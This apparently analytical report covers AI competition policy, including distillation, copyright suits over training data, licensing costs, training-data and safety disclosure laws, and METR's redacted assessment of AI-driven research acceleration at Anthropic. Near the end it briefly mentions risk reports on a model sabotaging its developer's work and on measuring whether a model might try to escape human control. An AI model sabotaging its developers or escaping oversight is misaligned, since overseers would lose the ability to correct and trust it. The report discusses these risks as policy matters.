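In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. If Beijing adopts the draft in this form, neither country's export rules will stop a foreigner with an ordinary account from distilling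 a model.

### Investment, security and a right in outputs

CNAS argues that distillation lets Chinese developers skip the costly steps and save their scarce chips for other work, and that once one of them has acquired a capability, others can distil it from that company's model. It also sees a security risk, because a distilled model can inherit dangerous skills without the safeguards around them. CNAS points to the Chinese security services' use of DeepSeek's models and argues that governments cannot wait for complete evidence.

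Distillation can discourage investment by shortening the time a lab has to profit from a new capability. Suppose a lab spends $600 million on a capability that earns it $100 million a month until followers match it. With a lead of eight months, it makes a profit of $200 million. If distillation shortens the lead to five months, it loses $100 million. Labs have kept spending more despite leads of about four months, so either their leads are worth more than in this example or they expect to profit in some other way.

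Sokhansanj answers that the leading labs learned from open-source software, published research and other people's writing, and that lawful distillation helps keep AI from falling under the control of a few companies. He wants a government institute to determine how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities before anyone adopts stronger measures.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both would let labs share signs of fraudulent accounts without fear of competition law, and both accept prosecution of people who gain access by deception. CNAS proposes sanctions rather than new intellectual property rights. Sokhansanj fears that calling distillation theft will create such rights anyway, first through spying laws aimed at foreigners and then through ordinary lawsuits between American companies.

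A property right in model outputs would concentrate capability much more than a law against fraudulent accounts. Such a law would not affect the insurer, and would affect the start-up only if it lied to get access. A property right could apply even to developers who had never used the lab's model, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, much of it unlabelled. A newcomer gathering training data could not tell which company's model had written a page. The largest labs could license one another's outputs, while the newcomer would have to pay all of them or risk being sued.

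## Copyright in training data as a cost of entry

Someone owns the copyright in nearly every book, news article and web page from the past century, and a large language model is trained on billions of pages. If developers need permission to use this writing, the price of permission adds to what a newcomer must spend to build a model.

### How training copies a book

To train a model on a novel, a developer downloads or scans the book, stores the file, strips out page numbers, splits the text into tokens and loads them into the memory of the training chips. Each of these steps makes a copy. Copyright owners control copying even if nobody outside the company sees the copies, and even if the finished model cannot reproduce a sentence of the novel.

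AI companies do not dispute that they copy works to train their models, according to *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* (Lemley and Noti-Victor, 2025). The American cases therefore depend on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The purpose and the market effect usually decide the case.

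To assess the purpose of a use, judges ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. Google won on this ground in 2015 after scanning millions of library books to build a search tool that showed short extracts. But in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photographer's picture. The portrait's new meaning was not enough for the foundation to win, because the photographer also licensed pictures to magazines. Lemley and Noti-Victor think this ruling made market effect the most important factor.

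Market effect normally means lost sales, and a chatbot seldom reproduces enough of a book to replace it. But some courts also count lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1995), an appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files, partly because Texaco could have bought permission from a clearing house. Critics call this reasoning circular because it counts the lost fee against fair use, when the owner is entitled to a fee only if the copying is not fair use.

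### Two rulings in San Francisco

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition from AI-written books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also held that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use.

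Two days later Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where 13 authors had sued over pirated books used to train Meta's Llama models. He thought they had overlooked their best argument, that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing ones. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of this, but Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

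The two judges disagreed about pirated books and the threat from machine-written ones, but both refused to count the fees that authors might have charged for training, which is the point that matters most for the cost of entry.

### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling on piracy left Anthropic facing a trial over about 480,000 books. US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work infringed, so Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a book. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small.

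Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It ended a case that might have produced an appeal ruling binding on every trial judge in California.

The $3,100 per book in the settlement was for pirated copies, and under Alsup's ruling a newcomer that buys its books can pay far less. If buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $20 in total, 500,000 books would cost $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement. If other courts follow Alsup, books are not much of a barrier even for a start-up.

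### Why the Ross ruling leaves chatbots open

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. Ross, a start-up founded by three University of Toronto students, made software that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are not under copyright. Ross hoped to replace Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes, which link to the matching passages.

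Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, according to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The "great" passages were usually the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross therefore learned from how Westlaw's editors matched headnotes to passages, as well as from the editors' wording.

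The judges held that Ross infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not fair use. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), they called the copying "minimally transformative at best" because training was only a step towards a competing research service.

The appeals court disagreed with the California judges about licence fees. The trial judge had already written that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported. The appeals court found that the market for headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Thomson Reuters had sold no such licences to outsiders, but the judges thought it sufficient that the company was training its own AI products on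 the headnotes. Mills's title overstates the ruling, because the licensing market was only one of several considerations.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Trial court, San Francisco | Trial court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Philadelphia |
| Material copied | Bought and pirated books | Pirated books | Legal headnotes |
| Was training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence offered | No |
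| Do lost training fees count? | No | No | Yes |

The case has limited implications for chatbots because Ross's software was not generative AI, as the court stressed, and because Ross was selling lawyers the same service as the company it copied from. A chatbot trained on a novel does not compete with that novel as directly, though one that answers questions about this morning's news comes closer to competing with a newspaper.

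Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expected pending AI cases to test the ruling almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group. Authors Alliance, an authors' group that favours broad access to knowledge, takes the other side in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection where there are only a few ways to express an idea.

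The ruling binds trial judges only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. It still matters to start-ups based elsewhere, because most venture-backed American start-ups incorporate in Delaware and a copyright owner can generally sue them there. A start-up based in San Francisco would probably ask the judge to move the case to California, though.

### Pending suits and the European opt-out

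The largest copyright test of generative AI is in New York, where one judge is handling a group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. They include one that the Authors Guild filed in September 2023 with novelists such as George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, and one that *The New York Times* filed that December. The newspaper alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles word for word. OpenAI says that its training is fair use and that its products do not replace newspapers. The suits were still pending in November 2026.

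Some copyright owners now challenge how developers obtained their data. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that it scraped their sites in violation of their terms and bypassed technical barriers. A developer might lose such a claim even if it wins on fair use.

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right. Most lawyers think text and data mining covers AI training. For online works, the owner must make the reservation machine-readable, for example in a file that tells web crawlers to stay out. Research organisations and libraries may mine works for scientific research even if the owner has reserved the right. The AI Act also requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

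Opt-outs favour companies that collected their data early. "Consent in Crisis", a 2024 study of crawler instructions, found that more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a standard web dataset, had been closed to AI crawlers within about a year. A developer that copied those sites in 2021 may still have the files, while one that starts in 2027 will have to negotiate for access or do without them.

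### A flat fee and a royalty

How much the price of data concentrates capability depends on how it is charged as well as how high it is. Suppose a leading company earns $50 billion a year and spends $25 billion on computing power, while a challenger earns $100 million and, with investors' money, spends $400 million on computing power. Copyright owners offer a bundle of licences for either a fixed $500 million or a royalty of 2% of revenue.

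| | Leader | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle | $500 million | $500 million |
| Bundle as a share of revenue | 1% | 500% |
| Bundle as a share of computing costs | 2% | 125% |
| Royalty | $1 billion | $2 million |
| Royalty as a share of computing costs | 4% | 0.5% |

The royalty costs more than the flat-fee bundle for any company earning over $25 billion. The leader would save $500 million a year by choosing the bundle, while the challenger would save $498 million by choosing the royalty. If the leader negotiates first and its contract becomes the industry's model, that model will probably be a flat fee.

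The $500 million bundle more than doubles the challenger's costs, but the challenger is not yet trying to build the strongest model in the world. If that took $5 billion of computing power, the bundle would add 10%, which is unlikely to deter an investor prepared to risk $5 billion. Computing power is a much larger obstacle at the frontier. A flat fee does the most harm to companies one or two tiers below, which have small budgets, keep prices down and often release their model weights.

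The risk of being sued for copyright infringement is harder for small companies to bear, because minimum statutory damages don't depend on the defendant's revenue. Infringing 100,000 registered works would cost any company at least $75 million. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion to settle and go on training models, but a start-up with the same library of pirated books would have closed.

### What developers have paid, and for what

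The prices that have become public are small beside the leaders' spending on computing power. Most come from press reports, since the contracts are confidential:

| Owner | Buyer and year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
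| HarperCollins | Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, shared with the author |

These four deals would cost a single buyer about $130 million a year, plus the price of the books. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but the deals would cover only a small fraction of the text a model learns from.

Most known deals do not appear to be exclusive. Reddit has sold its data to OpenAI and Google, the Associated Press has deals with both companies, and Condé Nast has sold to OpenAI and Amazon. But an owner can come close to exclusivity by choosing its customers. *The New York Times* licenses its articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. Such refusals are usual when the would-be buyer is a rival.

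### Paying for what may be free

AI companies argue in court that they do not need permission to train, in part because there is no market in training licences to harm. Yet they are creating that market by paying for licences. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this anticompetitive acquiescence, in which a large company accepts a cost it could have avoided because that cost will hurt its rivals more.

One argument is that OpenAI's payments to newspapers show that a licensing market exists. In a later case, a judge could count the lost fees against a start-up that did not pay, and the start-up could lose its fair use defence. It would then have to buy licences up front, which OpenAI did not have to do when it was the same size. Even if no judge ever counts the fees this way, the legal risk makes it harder for the start-up to raise money.

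Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that the companies buy licences partly for legal certainty, but they doubt that this is the whole explanation. The licences cover small parts of the training data, and the companies are still fighting dozens of lawsuits that each new licence makes harder to win.

The best precedent comes from internet radio. Around 2002, a US panel had to set the royalty that web stations would pay record labels, based on what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree. It rejected most of the sample contracts because the labels had arranged them to influence the result, and relied on one between the labels and Yahoo. A leader's contract therefore set the pattern, much as in the invented example above. Mark Cuban, who had worked on the Yahoo deal, later said it was "designed so that there would be less competition". Small stations needed a royalty based on a percentage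 of their revenue and could not afford the panel's rate, so Congress had to step in.

In their shorter account for ProMarket, a competition policy site, Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that it is hard to prove anticompetitive intent when the law is so uncertain. They want judges to review settlements for harm to outsiders, and to give licensing deals little weight when the use is highly transformative. They cite the Google Books case, where a judge rejected a settlement between Google and the book industry in 2011. The suit continued, and Google won four years later, setting a precedent that any company could use. Lemley discloses that he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending cases, and both would benefit if judges ignored licensing deals.

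This argument has two weaknesses. Many of the deals also let a chatbot display current articles, which is much harder to defend as fair use than training, so the companies would have needed to pay for that part anyway. And in *Ross*, the ruling that best fits the theory on lost fees, the court found a developing market based on Thomson Reuters' own products, without relying on a single outside licence. If judges are willing to do that, a start-up's position would be bad even without OpenAI's contracts, which make it somewhat worse.

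### Who gets sued

Shishene Jing, who investigated the AI industry while at the FTC, published a rebuttal in ProMarket in July 2026. She argues that a precedent hurts a start-up only if somebody sues it, wins and collects, and that copyright owners have little reason to try.

Suppose a suit costs $10 million to bring and has an even chance of success. Against a developer that would pay $1.5 billion if it lost, the expected return is $750 million. Against a start-up with $20 million, the expected return is at most $10 million, which only covers the cost of the suit, and the start-up will have spent some of its money on its own defence. Suing a start-up also brings worse publicity, because a newspaper looks less like an underdog against four engineers than against Google.

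Jing argues that small companies are seldom sued over generative AI, since the defendants so far are mostly companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and Midjourney. She finds the same pattern in patent litigation, where companies that own patents but make no products prefer to sue firms with plenty of cash. A rise of one standard deviation in a firm's cash holdings roughly doubles its odds of being sued. In response to the objection that fear of a suit could scare off investors, she argues that sophisticated investors will know small companies are rarely targets. She also expects any precedent on licensing markets to come from a case against a large defendant, because a plaintiff seeking a landmark ruling would not want to sue a company that might fold during the case.

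Two months later Thomson Reuters did exactly that. Ross stopped operating in early 2021, saying the suit had left it unable to raise money, and was already bankrupt when a judge first ruled against it on fair use in February 2025 (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Jing's arithmetic assumes that the plaintiff wants damages, but a plaintiff that wants to be rid of a competitor succeeds once the competitor closes, however little money it has left. Record labels also sued Udio, a music generator, in June 2024, two months after it announced its first $10 million of funding. In October 2025 Universal Music settled with Udio, which agreed to launch a licensed service.

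Jing is probably right about most start-ups, because they do not threaten any particular publisher, but probably wrong about those that compete with the owner of the data they need. Her list also omits demand letters and cancelled funding rounds, for the same reason published trade secret cases do.

She concedes two points that matter more than her disagreement with Lemley and Noti-Victor. First, if publishers form collective bodies that issue standard licences and claims, suing a small developer will become cheap, and copyright owners may start to do it in bulk. Second, an exclusive deal would shut rivals out of a collection however judges rule on fair use, at least if the material is not on the open web. She thinks competition law should focus on exclusive deals.

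### Would weaker copyright spread capability?

Copyhype, a blog on copyright law, argues that weak copyright helps the leading AI companies, contrary to the assumption so far that strong copyright does. If anyone may train on any work without paying, it argues, no independent business can make a living by producing good training data. Only large integrated companies can then pay for it, because they recover the cost through search, advertising or cloud computing.

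Copyhype's argument has some merit. Google has YouTube and Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and a start-up that could buy good data from independent sellers would depend less on such companies. But those collections stay private because the companies control the servers, not because of copyright, and a stronger copyright law would not oblige them to sell. Sellers of made-to-order data, such as firms that pay doctors or programmers to write worked examples, can also rely on contracts and secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit Copyhype's argument well, since both started without a platform of their own and reached the frontier on text that they mostly did not pay for.

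The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, claims that data is not a barrier to entry. This holds only while copying the data is lawful, which is in dispute. Unlike most scarce inputs, a web page is just as useful to the next company after one has used it, and Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of billions of pages.

In 2025 a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights. They performed about as well as the Llama 2 model of the same size, which Meta released in 2023. A developer restricted to such text can evidently build a respectable small model. Nobody knows whether it could get within a few months of the frontier, because nobody has spent as much on training a model with such a dataset as frontier developers spend on theirs.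 Lemley and Noti-Victor doubt that it could, and note that a similar collection, Common Corpus, does not work well in every field.

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that free use and strict rights both fail. Under free use, people put less effort into writing if a machine can take the result and satisfy their readers, while strict rights fail because there are few buyers.

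By the standard reasoning, a dominant buyer may turn down work worth more to it than the seller's price, because buying more can raise the price it pays everyone. Suppose an AI company buys articles from ten writers at $100 each, and an eleventh would accept $120. If the company has to pay everyone the same, the eleventh article costs it $120 plus an extra $20 for each of the other ten, or $320 in all. It will turn the article down even if the article is worth $300 to it. In Dai and colleagues' model, the loss is in quality, because creators who are paid too little put in too little effort.

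In Dai and colleagues' theoretical model, original writers lose most because the AI company prefers typical data, an effect they call an originality penalty. They also describe a "curse of precision", in which more people write with AI as it improves, their writing becomes more alike, and the next AI model is trained on poorer data. This can happen even if the company keeps buying new human work.

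Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the creators and divides the money according to what each one contributed. This restores efficiency in the model, but only under the assumption that the intermediary knows everyone's contribution and has no interests of its own. A real intermediary would be a powerful seller, and Jing expects collective bodies of this kind to make it worthwhile to sue small developers. A statute could instead impose a compulsory licence, which no owner could refuse to grant.

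Dai and colleagues take the AI companies' market power as given, so their model cannot predict how many developers there would be under each rule. But it does give reason to doubt that strong copyright would shift much money or power from AI companies to writers while there are so few buyers.

### Evidence that could settle it

The disagreement has lasted partly because the rival views make predictions that nobody has properly checked.

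| View | What should follow if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lemley and Noti-Victor: leaders' licences hurt entrants | Judges cite those licences against start-ups, or investors do | *Ross* counted a licensing market, but no AI company's deal had created it |
| Jing: precedents are toothless against the poor | Start-ups with little cash seldom receive claims | True of most published suits, but not of Ross or Udio |
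| Copyhype: weak copyright favours giants | Independent data sellers, and the start-ups that buy from them, do better where rights are strong | Sellers exist, but little is known about their smaller customers |
| Mercatus: data is no barrier | Developers using only free text stay close to the leaders | Shown for small models at the level of 2023 |
| Dai and colleagues: both rules fail | Pay falls furthest short for the most original work | A theoretical result, not yet tested |

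Comparing countries does little to show how copyright affects entry. Since 2019 Japan has allowed copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner, yet Japan has no frontier developer. This shows that permission to copy is not enough, which was already clear from the cost of computing power. It does not show whether such permission helps a country that has the chips.

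A comparison over time would be more informative. If *Ross* raises the cost of entry, investors in start-ups that train models on other people's text should have begun asking for more legal protection after September 2026, and the effect should be smaller for general-purpose start-ups than for those competing with a publisher. The terms of funding rounds and the insurance that start-ups buy would show this. The licences would show whether prices are flat or proportional to revenue, and whether any buyer asked for exclusivity. Unlike most academics, a competition authority can demand such documents.

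### Liability and open weights

Copyright poses a greater legal risk to developers that release their model weights than to those that keep them private. Anyone can probe an open-weight model for memorised text, and the developer cannot cut off their access. In 2025 researchers probed Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that the 70-billion-parameter version had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. A closed developer can filter such passages out of its model's output, but users can remove any filter supplied with an open-weight model.

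Memorisation matters more if a model's weights count as a copy of a memorised book, because every download would then distribute another copy. Courts in two countries reached different conclusions in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised, and that the EU's text-mining exception did not cover this. A London court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. The cases differ because the Munich court had evidence of memorised lyrics, and higher courts may reverse either ruling.

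A royalty also suits open-weight models badly. It rescued the challenger in the invented example, but 2% of the revenue from a free model is nothing, and copyright owners will not accept that. They would probably ask for a flat fee, which hurts small developers most, or refuse to license their work to anyone who publishes weights. If a judge orders a model withdrawn, a closed developer can switch it off, but an open-weight developer cannot recall the copies that thousands of people may already have.

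The burden would differ by country. Copyright, like a patent, is territorial, so copying books in Hangzhou to train a model there does not infringe US copyright. US copyright law could apply when people download the weights in the United States, but only if the weights count as a copy. The strongest open-weight models are already Chinese, and the best American one was about three months further behind in Raschka's December figures. A rule that made American developers pay for training data would probably leave open weights available and widen that gap.

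## Disclosure rules: who learns what, and whether capability spreads

A novelist who wants a developer to pay for training on a book first has to find out that the developer used it, and developers seldom volunteer this. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. California and New York have also passed laws requiring developers to disclose safety information. These rules limit trade secrecy, so in principle they could help lagging developers catch up with the leaders as well as inform the public.

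### What a rival could use

Whether a disclosure spreads capability depends on what the developer reveals and who sees it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that lawmakers should treat each audience separately, because competitors use information differently from the general public or the people an algorithm affects. They write mainly about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, but the approach also suits frontier models, where lawmakers can ask whether a rival could build a better model from what a developer reveals.

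| What the developer reveals | To the public | To rightsholders | To a regulator | To an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Barely, unless it gives the mix | Barely, unless it gives the mix | Only after a leak | Only after a leak |
| Safety practices | Barely | Barely | Only after a leak | Only after a leak |
| Training method | Yes | Yes, if they build models or pass it on | Only after a leak | Only after a leak |
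| Weights | Yes, if the rival is behind | Yes, on the same conditions | Only after a leak | Only after a leak |

A rival learns nothing new from a training-data summary that names Wikipedia and Reddit. The summary becomes useful if it gives the proportion of each source, as OpenAI's GPT-3 paper did, because finding a good mix takes many experiments. Access to the weights lets a lagging developer start from the leader's model, but doesn't reveal how to train the next one.

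Some rightsholders also compete with AI labs. Google owns YouTube, and Thomson Reuters trains its own AI on Westlaw, so a detailed report to copyright owners could reach a competitor. Regulators and auditors normally have to keep what they learn confidential. With auditors, the main risk is staff turnover, because other labs would like to hire anyone who can follow a lab's training records.

### Europe's public summary and confidential file

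Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. On the European Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume. They need only describe in general terms any private datasets that are not publicly known. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle of which covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

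A publisher can therefore check whether its website is on the list, but a rival learns almost nothing about how the developer filtered, weighted or ordered the data. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets.

The Act also makes developers write a much more revealing file covering the model's architecture, number of weights, training methods, main design choices and computing power. Only the EU's AI Office and national regulators can demand it, and they must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence don't have to prepare either document. This exemption doesn't apply to models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations.

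So Europe does compel disclosure of training methods, but only to officials. Followers gain nothing from it unless the file leaks.

### xAI's challenge to California's law

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to describe their training data on their websites (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The description must cover sources, types of data, intellectual property status, personal information, processing and synthetic data, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from the policy group CAIDP. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and, unlike the EU's rules, makes no express allowance for trade secrets.

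xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair payment, and xAI argues that publishing a trade secret destroys it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports xAI's claim that the quality and uniqueness of training data are central to a model's performance, which is why developers invest so heavily in finding it. xAI also says that the law is too vague and unlawfully compels speech, as the Institute for Law & AI explains.

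In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, in the federal trial court for central California, refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI could sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret.

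The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI has to explain why its position is different. They may also have found it easy because the law requires little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. The summary may name a dataset and the period when xAI collected it, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. If a vague summary satisfies the law, xAI can publish one without losing much, but it won't tell the illustrator much either.

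The Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) partly supports both xAI and California. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected when the government proposed to reveal test data the company had submitted. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had received under a promise of confidentiality. It would not owe compensation for data Monsanto had submitted once the law warned that disclosure was possible, because Monsanto had then accepted the terms in order to sell its products. By that logic, xAI's claim is strongest for systems it released before California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, and weak for later ones. Jones Walker also identifies the law's retroactive reach as an issue to watch.

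A later case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), is more helpful to xAI. The federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The companies had plenty of warning, but the court did not consider permission to keep selling cigarettes in one state a fair exchange for their recipes.

xAI's appeal reached oral argument on 18 November, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had not ruled by 28 November. California told the judges that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Several groups filed briefs on its side. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the free-speech institute at Columbia University says that AI companies act as gatekeepers of information about their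 own systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups.

The Ninth Circuit could also temporarily block only part of AB 2013. On 9 November it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Its ruling on AB 2013 will decide only the temporary block, so the main case will continue either way.

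### Safety reports and redactions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is largely similar and also permits redactions.

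A rival would learn very little about building models from these documents. They describe danger thresholds, tests and decision procedures, and a developer can remove anything more revealing. But nobody routinely compares the public version with the full one, so readers have to trust the developer's judgment about what counts as a secret.

Outside auditors could make that comparison. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so one of the groups that agreed to an auditor is also fighting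 a public data summary in California.

Like auditors, insurers, corporate buyers and investors could use more information without becoming competitors. An insurer setting a premium, for example, has little use for a training recipe. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for standardised disclosures that these three groups can use to judge and price AI risk.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

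METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had the closest look yet inside a leading lab. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices but could require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They were there to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says it interviewed staff and saw data on each stage of training, the computing power spent in each domain, unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model.

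METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some items hard to describe without giving them away.

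Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the full report showed how the company divides its computing power between training on text and practising on tasks, and how much each extra dollar improves the model, a rival could immediately adjust its own budget and skip months of trials. For most safety subjects, such as how a lab tests for dangerous biological knowledge, the evidence about risk is separate from the details of how to build the model, but evidence that AI is accelerating AI research consists largely of those details.

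The redactions withheld a good deal from the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the missing parts include METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Readers can see that METR sees no clear bottlenecks, but they cannot check its reasoning. Mowshowitz also thinks METR is hinting that its full case is stronger than the published one, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is.

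METR's access revealed that Anthropic had told the public less than it told its evaluator about how close AI was to doubling the speed of its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same risk report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

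The redactions have also become a bigger problem. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. The public version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 omitted five passages that METR (2026) had seen. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's reasoning. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

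Auditors work best with a settled standard, as accountants have. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has no such standard. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could easily verify, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, fears that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' judgments without being able to inspect them, because outside scientists would need to see the evidence and argue about it.

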